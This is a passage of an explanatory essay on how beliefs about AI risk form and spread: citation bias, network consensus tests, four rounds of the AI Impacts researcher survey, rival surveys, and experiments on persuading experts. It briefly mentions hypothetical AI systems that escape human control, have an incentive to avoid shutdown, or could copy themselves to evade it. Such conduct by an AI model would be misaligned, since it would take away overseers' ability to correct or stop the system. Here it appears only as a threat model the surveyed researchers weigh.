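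Greenberg calls this citation bias. He also describes amplification, in which papers with no new data expand support for a claim. If ten papers cite a review and the review cites four experiments, there are 40 citation chains linking the papers to the experiments, but still only four experiments. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations rose sevenfold while supportive chains rose 777-fold, to 220,553. Four reviews by the same research group were part of 95% of these supportive chains, and only 28 chains supported the critical view.

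Some facts were invented. One paper had suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease, but a later paper cited it for the unqualified claim that the deposits come before other damage. Greenberg found bias or invention of this kind in eight of nine successful grant applications he obtained under freedom of information law.

Greenberg tested whether bias had created the claim's authority by simulating a network in which everyone who cited supportive evidence also cited the comparable critical evidence. Five of the six neglected papers then became authorities too. A reader therefore couldn't judge the evidence from the number of papers that repeated the claim. Greenberg ran no experiments on muscle, and his simulation doesn't show that the claim is false.

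Other fields have similar problems. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a citation network built from 51 studies of surgery for cancer that has spread to the lungs. Those studies cited one another heavily, but an article that questioned whether the operation works received only two citations. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* uses citation networks to trace claims about irrigation, food and water.

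### Reading consensus from a citation network

Greenberg had to read every statement to decide whether it was supportive. In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010), the sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman tried to detect agreement from citation patterns alone. They reasoned that rival camps mostly cite their own side, but that as a dispute ends, researchers start citing a common core of work and the camps become harder to tell apart.

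Modularity measures how sharply a network divides into groups. It is the share of links inside groups minus the share that random linking would produce:

Q = Σᵢ [lᵢ/L − (dᵢ/2L)²]

Here L is the total number of links, lᵢ is the number inside group i, and dᵢ is the number of link ends in group i. In the ten-link network above, safety researchers have 12 of the 20 link ends and ethics researchers have 8. Q is therefore (0.5 − 0.6²) + (0.3 − 0.4²), or 0.28. This equals the homophily of 80% minus the 52% expected by chance.

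In the consensus test, an algorithm searches for groups among papers that haven't been labeled in advance, and it will find some even in a random network. *Community Structure of the Physical Review Citation Network* (2009) reports a modularity of 0.543 for a network of physics papers, and 0.18 to 0.25 for 20 randomly rewired versions of it. The analyst judges consensus by the trend, calculating modularity for successive periods, adjusting for the growing number of papers, and checking whether modularity falls and stays low.

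The method is easiest to follow in a later paper by adams and Light (2015), *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes*. Judges in two US Supreme Court cases had to consider whether researchers agreed on how children of same-sex couples fare. In a network of 19,430 publications, modularity was high until the mid-1980s, fell sharply over the next decade and then stayed low. This suggested that researchers agreed, but not on what, so adams and Light also read the most-cited tenth of papers from selected periods. The later papers mostly found no difference between these children and others. The keyword search had also picked up irrelevant work, such as twin studies. adams and Light repeated the analysis on smaller networks built outwards from sources cited in court briefs and a paediatricians' statement, and found the same pattern, though agreement came somewhat later.

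Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark objected that the test has little value unless it separates supportive citations from critical ones. Two camps that constantly attack each other's papers will have many links between them, which could look like agreement. *Community detection in networks with positive and negative links* (2008) offers a remedy for networks in general, which is to count hostile links as evidence that two points belong in different groups. Shwed and Bearman (2012) replied in *Symmetry Is Beautiful* that their critics had misunderstood the role of groups in the test, and that sorting citations by attitude would bring back the expert judgement they wanted to avoid. Their reply is a stronger defence of the method's impartiality than of its accuracy.

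Modularity can also change for reasons unrelated to agreement. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* found that modularity generally rose in two HIV/AIDS journals between 1988 and 2008, but dropped sharply around the time the journals began labeling articles by discipline.

It isn't clear that anyone has applied either method to AI risk. Jehn and colleagues used modularity to sort documents into clusters, but they didn't track how it changed over time, which the consensus test requires. Greenberg's approach would suit a narrow claim such as the 2061 estimate. Someone could count how many later authors say it came from people who had published at two machine learning conferences, and how many attribute it to "experts" in general. The broader claim that AI could escape human control would be harder to trace, because researchers disagree about what counts as primary evidence for it.

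The modularity test could mislead in either direction. If interpretability researchers and specialists in scalable oversight each increasingly cite their own colleagues, modularity will rise even if they all agree about the danger. If sceptics publish elsewhere or ignore the subject, modularity could be low because the people who write about AI risk already agree. Most AI researchers have never published on AI risk, so a citation network of that literature wouldn't include their views.

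## What AI researchers believe, and how far their views have moved

Between 2022 and 2024, the share of papers about AI safety at the three main machine learning conferences quadrupled, but researchers' estimates of the danger moved much less. The longest record of those estimates is ESPAI, a survey that AI Impacts has sent four times to authors at leading AI venues. In the latest round, about half of respondents gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction or something comparably bad, up from slightly under half in the round before.

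### Four rounds of one survey

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds and compares them with the first, from 2016. AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, and the Hungarian business site Portfolio summarised the results that month. Because answers to such questions change with the wording, the table includes only questions that AI Impacts has kept the same. This excludes few questions, since AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all of them as identical to those of earlier rounds.

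| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors from | NeurIPS, ICML | NeurIPS, ICML | Six venues | Six venues |
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| Chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome | Median 5% | Median 5%, mean 14% | Median 5%, mean 9% | Not in press reports |
| Chance of extinction or severe disempowerment | Not asked | Median 5% | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
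| Year by which high-level machine intelligence is 50% likely | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Year by which full automation of labour is 50% likely | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |
| Want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% | 72% |

High-level machine intelligence means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour means that unaided machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

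In the older of the two questions about catastrophe, respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, the worst of which is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In the newer one, they estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of ...". Someone who answers 10% to the newer question may mostly have disempowerment in mind.

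The measures in the table changed at different times. Support for more safety research rose by 19 points between 2016 and the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT and the two public warnings of 2023, and has hardly risen since. The expected date for high-level machine intelligence moved by only a year over the same period, then became 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The mean estimate for an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9% between those two surveys, which suggests that researchers don't always worry more when advanced AI seems closer. Some of that fall may come from differences in who completed the survey. Only 559 people answered the question in 2022, and 27% of that year's respondents did not finish the survey, compared with 5% in 2023.

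Researchers also disagree about how fast AI should advance. In 2024, AI Impacts asked what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity. Portfolio reports that 34% chose faster progress, 29% the current speed and 34% slower progress. The total for slower progress was about the same as in 2023, but the share who chose "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%.

### Why the median doubled

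The median answer to the direct question about extinction or disempowerment doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. The mean rose less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the 2023 mean.

The median doubled because people tend to answer in round numbers. Far more say 5% or 10% than 7%, so the median stays at 5% until half the respondents give 10% or more, and then it jumps to 10%.

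Suppose eleven researchers give these percentages, in order:

0, 1, 1, 2, 5, **5**, 10, 10, 20, 50, 75

The median of the eleven answers is the sixth, 5%, and the mean is 16.3%. If one of the two people who said 5% changed their answer to 10%, the median would double to 10%, but the mean would rise only to 16.7%. If instead the most worried person went from 75% to 95%, the mean would rise to 18.1% and the median would stay at 5%.

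In 2023, 47% of those who got the direct question gave an answer of at least 10%, just under the half needed to bring the median to 10%. For 2024, Portfolio reports this share only for three versions of the question combined, where it was 51% of 1,489 people. The same combined share for 2023, weighted by the number of respondents to each version, was 46.5%. The doubling of the median thus reflects a rise of about 4.5 percentage points in the share who answered 10% or more. Allowing for sampling error, the rise was probably between 1 and 8 points.

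A bigger change can leave the median where it was. Between 2022 and 2023, the share who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%, a change more than twice as large, but the median was 5% in both years. Had the 2022 share been three points higher, that year's median would have been 10%, and AI Impacts would have had to report that it halved in 2023. The share of researchers at or above a fixed level, such as 10%, is therefore a better measure of movement than the median. Brief reports usually give only the mean and the median, as the Czech technology site SMARTmania did for 2024 in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

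### What worries them most

Another large survey seems to contradict all this. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a study from University College London (UCL), analysed answers from 4,260 researchers who had posted AI papers on arXiv. In June and July 2024, the team asked them, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team then sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three.

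The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came to 3.4%, and alignment and control, counted separately, came to 4.0%. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* points out that existential risk was not in the top ten.

Where existential risk ranks depends on how the coders divided the answers. Combined with alignment and control, it would cover up to 7.4% of answers, enough for fourth place. The UCL team put "eventual disempowerment of humans" in a separate category, with 1.0% of answers, though ESPAI counts severe disempowerment together with extinction. Adding that category and those for advanced AI and unspecified safety fears gives at most 12%. But merging categories would increase the totals for other worries too. Nearly a quarter of answers mentioned malicious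 use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. However one groups the answers, only a small minority named loss of control.

The two surveys can both be right because ESPAI measures how likely researchers think extinction is, while the UCL question measures what worries them most. Ingrid, the invented researcher who puts extinction at 10% but worries most about job loss, would count toward the 51% in ESPAI but not the 3% in the UCL survey. If the two samples held similar views, and everyone who named existential risk also gave it at least a 10% chance, then about one in fifteen researchers in that 10%-or-higher group would name it as their greatest worry.

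The best evidence for this explanation is in ESPAI itself, where the same pool of people answered both kinds of question. AI Impacts asked how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. In 2024, 83% said that AI making false information easy to spread deserves substantial or extreme concern. For two scenarios about powerful AI systems with badly set goals, the figures were 46% and 43%. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI. People with such mixed views could easily give a worrying probability in one survey and name an everyday problem in the other.

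O'Donovan and colleagues' survey question doesn't fully support their conclusion that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. In the survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, but only about 5% of that group named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Most people who expect very capable AI evidently name something else when limited to one answer. Reading ESPAI as evidence that half of AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction would be the opposite mistake.

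### How far to trust the numbers

O'Donovan and colleagues object to ESPAI's basic approach of asking researchers for probabilities. They argue that it treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are. The second criticism seems unfair to the survey, though it does apply to headlines that report only a median. Grace and colleagues publish the full spread of answers, and report that 64% of respondents in 2023 gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

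The criticism of framing is stronger. In 2023, AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents different versions of the extinction question. One asked how likely future AI advances were to cause the catastrophe, and another asked how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause it. Losing control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so the second probability shouldn't be higher. Yet the median answer was 10% for the second version and 5% for the first. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% was also higher for the second version, at 51% rather than 47%. The change in wording therefore shifted answers about as much as they shifted in the fourteen months between the 2023 and 2024 rounds.

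Framing matters even more for dates. Some respondents estimated how many years it would take for machine intelligence to become 50% likely, while others estimated its probability by certain years. The typical forecast was 17 years in the first group and 34 in the second. In 2024, the expected dates for high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour were still 56 years apart, although the two sound like nearly the same achievement.

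In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, replies that the team asks the same thing in several ways to expose such effects, and reports them. This is good practice, but it doesn't show which version comes closest to what researchers believe. Many researchers may have no settled number until someone asks for one.

An experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) raises a related doubt. They gave a group of college graduates examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for the probability of AI catastrophe in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than those from the usual question. AI Impacts replies that a researcher who meant 0.0001% would type 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or higher estimates. The first reply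 is fairly convincing, but the second is weaker because people who already find the risk plausible have more reason to think about it.

#### Who answers

A reader commenting on Grace's forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) raised the problem of non-response bias, arguing that many AI researchers aren't very worried and so may not have opened the survey, and that they would probably have answered differently from those who did. Self-selection can have large effects. Before a public event at Harvard on AI and existential risk, the audience's mean answer to almost the same question as the survey's was 50.5%.

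AI Impacts has several replies to the concern that people interested in AI risk were more likely to respond. Its 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and it paid respondents about $50 each, which should attract people with no interest in AI risk. Of those who began the survey, 95% finished it, so few left when they reached the questions about extinction. Only 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought little or very little about the subject, the median estimate of the risk was still 5%.

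These replies make it unlikely that AI safety enthusiasts produced the result, but they don't rule out a milder bias. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If the true share among everyone invited was only 50%, response rates of 17.4% among those people and 12.6% among the others would have produced the 58%. AI Impacts found gaps of about this size between demographic groups. Women responded at about 66% of the overall rate, and people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates responded at 84% of it. These low response rates would skew the result in different directions, since the women gave less extreme forecasts and the Asian-educated researchers gave higher medians for catastrophe. Nobody has measured the gap in response rates between worried and unworried researchers, because their views aren't known until they answer.

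The UCL survey has the same problem, probably worse, since it offered no payment. O'Donovan and colleagues put their response rate at 7.6%, while AI Impacts puts it at 4%. Both figures are correct. Of the 99,516 authors invited, 7.6% started the survey, 5.3% finished it and 4.3% were included in the analysis. ESPAI's 15% for 2023 also counts everyone who entered any answer, so 7.6% is the fair comparison. AI Impacts also criticises the UCL team for leaving out 20% of completed surveys, but its own 2024 round had to leave out 23% of responses because they came from people it had invited by mistake.

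#### Who pays, and who can forecast

Open Philanthropy, which also funds much of the AI safety field, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the AI Impacts survey. This funding has made critics suspicious, and Scientific American headlined its article on the 2023 round *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. A reader of the forum post *2022 AI expert survey results* wondered whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's logo on the survey had put some people off and attracted others. AI Impacts says it tried several combinations of logos in 2022 and got similar response rates, 8–9% before reminders. It also says that money for such work has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please any one funder, and that much of the money went to respondents.

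A sponsor probably influences a survey's questions more than its answers. An organisation interested in existential risk asks for the probability of extinction, which leads to headlines about extinction. If a team suspects that a few powerful voices dominate the debate, it asks what worries people most, and the headlines are about other concerns.

Other teams' results are a better check on the sponsor's influence, and Grace and colleagues list several. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 authors from NeurIPS and ICML. The median probability they gave for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, less than half of ESPAI's figure, though Zhang's team had reworded many of the questions. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. These figures vary a good deal, but none suggests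 that concern is confined to a few activists.

Grace and colleagues accept that even a perfect sample of AI researchers might be bad at predicting catastrophe. Their respondents are experts on AI rather than on forecasting, and their answers differ so widely that most of them must be far from the truth. In a 2022 forecasting exercise, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, gave 0.38%. AI Impacts defends the survey on the more modest grounds that it disproves a claim people used to make, that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. That is enough for studying how an idea spreads, because even an inaccurate estimate can show what a researcher believes.

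### Newer surveys

The 2024 round was 21 months old when AI Impacts published it, and several groups have questioned experts since. None used ESPAI's questions, so their results can't be added to the table.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same experts in repeated waves and also surveys superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the spring 2026 wave. The median expert gave a 50% chance that, by 2030, an AI model will succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028. This milestone is much narrower than ESPAI's high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task, so a date earlier than ESPAI's 2042 doesn't show that experts' expectations have moved.

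In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts see about a 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Forecasters disagreed about how soon governments will restrict the release of AI models. Those who expected early restrictions took Anthropic's voluntary withholding of its Mythos model as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived, while those who expected late restrictions argued that voluntary restraint by companies takes the place of government action.

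According to a comment on the forum post *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute at first reported one LEAP result as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts had instead estimated the share of panel members who would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid, and their average answer was 23%. An expert could give that answer because she was sure progress would be slow but expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid, or because she saw a 23% chance that everyone would call it rapid. The institute corrected the wording after readers complained.

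*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late-2025 Delphi study of 272 international experts, in which participants answered in rounds and could revise their answers after seeing a summary of everyone else's. The experts judged that 18 of 24 risks would have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if AI development continued as usual. They judged that five risks, including dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power, would still exceed 10% with practical countermeasures.

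"Catastrophic" here could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A single hurricane can cause losses on that scale, so the study has little to do with existential risk. The estimates are also hard to combine. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The risks overlap, so the combined chance is lower, but it seems doubtful that most of the experts believed it was anything close to 85%. They may have judged each risk separately without considering the total. Participants in a Delphi study also influence one another by design, so agreement among the 272 participants should not be counted as 272 independent judgements.

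The most recent and smallest poll, run by the publication Cybernews from 1 to 9 October 2026, questioned 103 people who had written AI papers, including preprints. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% found it very plausible, and 33% somewhat plausible, that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Still, 48.5% expected AI's long-run effect to be good. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same poll, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

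With 103 people, even a perfectly random sample has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The poll also took place within weeks of Coxon's resignation, when AI risk was getting heavy news coverage. Its majority for slowing or stopping can't show that researchers have changed their minds since 2024, when 34% of ESPAI respondents preferred slower progress, because those respondents said which pace would make them most optimistic, not what anyone should do.

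All these surveys probably miss many of the people closest to the most advanced systems. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are likely to be underrepresented in ESPAI, because their employers publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey. The nonprofit Palisade Research has released interviews with twelve current and former employees of three such companies. According to SMARTmania, Geoffrey Irving put the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda put it at 10% or more. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are overrepresented, so the interviews can't make up for the people the surveys miss.

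### Changed minds or changed membership

Suppose the rise from 46.5% to 51% is real. It may be conversion, with researchers raising their estimates, or a composition effect.

Call researchers who belonged to ESPAI's population in both rounds "returning", and let q be their share of the 2024 population. If C is the share of returning researchers who give at least 10%, and N is the share of newcomers who do, then

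overall share = qC + (1 − q)N

If nobody changed their mind, and those who left the population had the same views as those who stayed, then the share among those who stayed is still 46.5%. For the overall share to reach 51%, the share among newcomers must be 64.5% if they make up a quarter of the population, 55.5% if they make up half, and 52.5% if they make up three quarters.

The number of newcomers must have been large. The 2023 round surveyed authors from 2022, and the 2024 round surveyed authors from 2023. The three main conferences accepted about a third more papers in 2023 than in 2022. If the number of authors grew in step, newcomers made up at least a quarter of the later group even if nobody left, and plenty of authors don't publish at these venues every year. Newcomers would therefore need to have been only somewhat more worried than everyone else to shift the overall results.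 But Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to estimates of an extremely bad outcome in 2023, so there was no sign at that point of a more worried younger generation.

The mix of respondents could also have changed, even if the population didn't. The response rate fell from 15% to 10% between the two rounds. Suppose 46.5% of the population was worried in both years, and worried and unworried researchers were equally likely to respond in 2023. If 11.0% of the worried and 9.2% of the others responded in 2024, that year's survey would show 51% worried. A gap of less than two percentage points between the groups' response rates would therefore produce the whole apparent shift.

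The data are just as consistent with researchers changing their minds, and many more may have done so than the net rise suggests. If 12% of researchers raised their estimates to 10% or more while 7.5% lowered theirs below 10%, the share at 10% or more would rise by the same 4.5 points, even though nearly a fifth of researchers had moved across the 10% threshold.

Older and larger changes could also reflect newcomers' views rather than people changing their minds. Support for more safety research rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022. If four fifths of the 2022 population had joined since 2016, and 73% of those newcomers favoured more safety research, support would have risen that much even if no one from the 2016 population had changed their mind.

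The evidence that AI researchers changed their minds is clearer for when advanced AI will arrive than for how dangerous it will be. In the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds, the expected date for high-level machine intelligence moved earlier by 13 years, probably too fast for newcomers alone to explain. The expansion from two venues to six didn't cause the change either, since respondents from the original two had very similar opinions to the full sample.

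To tell whether researchers changed their minds or the mix of respondents changed, a survey has to ask the same people the same question twice. Zhang and colleagues did this for timelines. A team member's comment on *2022 AI expert survey results* explains that people who answered in both 2016 and 2019 got exactly the same question both times. LEAP could do this for catastrophe if it repeated a question word for word, although its panel consists of chosen experts rather than AI authors in general.

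By chance alone, few researchers would have answered more than one of AI Impacts' existing surveys. If AI Impacts invited 10,000 of the same researchers in 2023 and 2024, and the response rates of 15% and 10% were independent, about 150 would have answered both times. The actual number is probably higher, since people who answer one survey are more likely to answer another. The question about extremely bad outcomes would be the best one for comparing their answers, because AI Impacts asks it of every respondent rather than a random subset.

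A planned panel would work better. AI Impacts could resurvey everyone who answered in 2023, give each person the same version of each question, and count how many crossed 10% in either direction. If 12% had really moved up and 7.5% down, the panel would need about 750 people to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A separate sample of newcomers would supply N. AI Impacts would also need to ask some people the question twice within a few weeks, before much could have changed. Someone who wavers between 5% and 10% may give either answer on a given day, and without that check the panel would count some of this wavering as conversion.

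## Whether exposure to the arguments changes minds

AI researchers who know the arguments about advanced AI tend to be more worried than those who don't. This is weak evidence that the arguments persuade anyone, because worried people also have more reason to read them. Several teams have presented the arguments to people and tested whether their views changed. They mostly found small shifts, and seldom checked whether they lasted.

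### Familiarity and concern

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and about 10% replied. Respondents rated their familiarity with several concepts on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well", and said how far they agreed with nine statements about AI risk.

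One of the concepts was instrumental convergence, the idea behind Omohundro's chess robot: self-protection is useful to systems with very different goals. The abstract wrongly states that only 21% of respondents had heard of it. That is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it, and the 63% listed as unfamiliar in a table in the paper had either never heard of it or had only heard of it. At least 37% had therefore heard of it.

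Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Some other gaps look wider. For example, 15% of people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well agreed that we can always turn off an AI system that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

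A few safety specialists may account for much of this correlation. Field found most of them through the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey. Their average answers are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. They averaged 1.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, where 1 is strong disagreement, while academics averaged 3.27. If those seven also scored two points higher than everyone else on familiarity, they would account for more than half of the correlation.

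Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. That could be true, but familiarity and concern would also be correlated if concern came first. Worried people have a reason to look up the literature, and people who find the idea absurd may stop reading early. Social influence could contribute too, since a student who joins a safety group learns its vocabulary and gains worried colleagues at the same time. The sample could also mislead, because sceptics who know the literature well may ignore an invitation to another survey about it.

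Other data on familiarity are mixed. Vael Gates, who interviewed 97 AI researchers in 2022, reports in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* (2023) that those who had already heard of AI safety were slightly more sympathetic to the arguments. But in the Harvard audience whose high estimates the previous section described, people who had read a lot about the risk arrived with about the same estimates as people who had read little.

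### Five minutes' reading and an hour's conversation

Field's survey also included an experiment in which respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading one of four short texts, assigned at random: an excerpt by Stuart Russell on alignment, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy that is mostly about technologies other than AI, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI. The WIRED article didn't mention existential risk and served as the comparison.

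Concern rose slightly, but the changes were not statistically significant, and very different texts had similar effects. Field takes this as a sign that people hold firm worldviews and defend them against new arguments. The experiment was too small to show that, because only 87 people got past the readings, about 22 per text. If people's answers before and after reading correlate at 0.8, a comparison between two groups of 22 will reliably detect a difference of about 0.6 points on the five-point scale, which is a lot to expect from five minutes' reading, but could easily miss anything smaller.

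Gates interviewed 97 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, choosing 92 of them from submissions to NeurIPS and ICML. Gates presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. The researchers were split on both. Those who disagreed often expected testing or human oversight to catch the problem, or thought designers would not choose an objective that caused it.

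Gates emailed 86 of the researchers five to six months after the interviews, and 82 replied. In *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews*, Shermohammed and Gates (2023) report that 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. The replies came before ChatGPT was released, so they can't be a reaction to it.

The 51% is hard to interpret for other reasons. Gates asked a yes-or-no question that didn't specify a direction of change, so a researcher who came away more certain that the arguments fail could also answer yes. There was no comparison group that had talked to Gates for an hour about something else. Because the interviewer asked the question, some people may have said yes out of politeness.

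Gates also asked 58 people during the interview whether they had changed their mind about anything, and 24 (41%) said yes. But Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed. If none of the 39 people who weren't asked had changed their minds, the share among all 97 would be 25%. People who said yes were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later, with a correlation of 0.49. This is some evidence that the later answers reflected a real effect, although some people may have said yes both times out of politeness.

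Little else predicted who would be affected. According to Gates, neither the date by which a researcher expected advanced AI nor their sympathy for the arguments did. Oddly, none of those who did something new at work had said during the interview that they might work on alignment. Of the 55 people with an answer on that point, 13 were potentially interested, and nearly all of them wanted to learn more first, or needed a specific research question or some incentive. Many of the others said they had different research priorities or skills, so an argument can affect what researchers believe without giving them anything to work on.

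Researchers also clearly prefer some ways of presenting the case to others. In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, Gates and Burns (2022) asked about 28 conference authors to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety and rate each on a seven-point scale for how much they liked it, agreed with it and learned from it. The researchers preferred essays by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and rated a talk on power-seeking AI by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lowest. In their comments, they objected to philosophy, speculation and appeals to fear, and asked for empirical evidence.

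This ranking doesn't show which text would change the most minds. A researcher might enjoy Steinhardt's essays without changing their estimate, or dislike Carlsmith's talk and still be thinking about it a month later. A forum reader also pointed out that some of the better-liked texts say less about existential risk, so readers may have had less to object to. Everyone received the texts in a set order, which could have affected the ratings, and the second-ranked text was a talk by Gates.

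### Months of paid argument

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to forecast threats to humanity in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that helped other people forecast better. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially moved the other's views, which suggests that lack of time was not the main obstacle to persuasion. The AI experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

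The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a smaller, more intensive format, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls in April and May 2023. The institute chose 11 "concerned" participants and 11 "sceptics" because they disagreed so strongly. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts whom people in effective altruism had suggested, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

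| Median in each group | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 31 | 80 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

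The gap between the two groups' estimates of catastrophe shrank by a fifth in percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. The odds that group gave to catastrophe were still about 208 times the sceptics' at the end, down from about 333 times at the start. Many participants also said that the project's arguments weren't the reason their estimates changed.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. However, one reader on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the first point on the concerned group's list, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. The groups disagreed about how quickly very capable AI would transform the world, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society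 would respond, but not about whether such AI will arrive this century. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the extinction of large mammals after humans arrived.

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Even the answer to this question would close only about 5% of the gap between their estimates on average.

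An invented example shows why two people who respond sensibly to a good crux may still end up far apart. Suppose a concerned person puts the risk at 25%, thinks such a finding is 60% likely, and would move to 30% if it occurred and 17.5% if it didn't. A sceptic puts the risk at 0.1%, thinks the finding is 10% likely, and would move to 0.55% if it occurred and 0.05% if it didn't. If the finding occurs, the sceptic's estimate becomes more than five times as high, but the gap between them widens from 24.9 points to about 29.5, because the concerned person's estimate rises by five points. If it doesn't, the gap narrows to about 17.5 points.

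The sceptics generally found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities. This fits the explanation that concern grows as people see what AI systems do. Both groups also said they would learn a lot from whether their peers changed their views, so social influence may play a part too. Deferring to well-informed peers can be reasonable, but not if those peers are waiting for one another to change their views.

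Another forum reader argued that a long, complicated argument is probably weak if it fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records. Later evidence weakens that inference. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing near-term accuracy* covers 38 of the tournament's questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress. Accuracy on short-term questions may not carry over to forecasts for 2100, but the sceptics' record so far gives the other side little reason to defer to them on AI.

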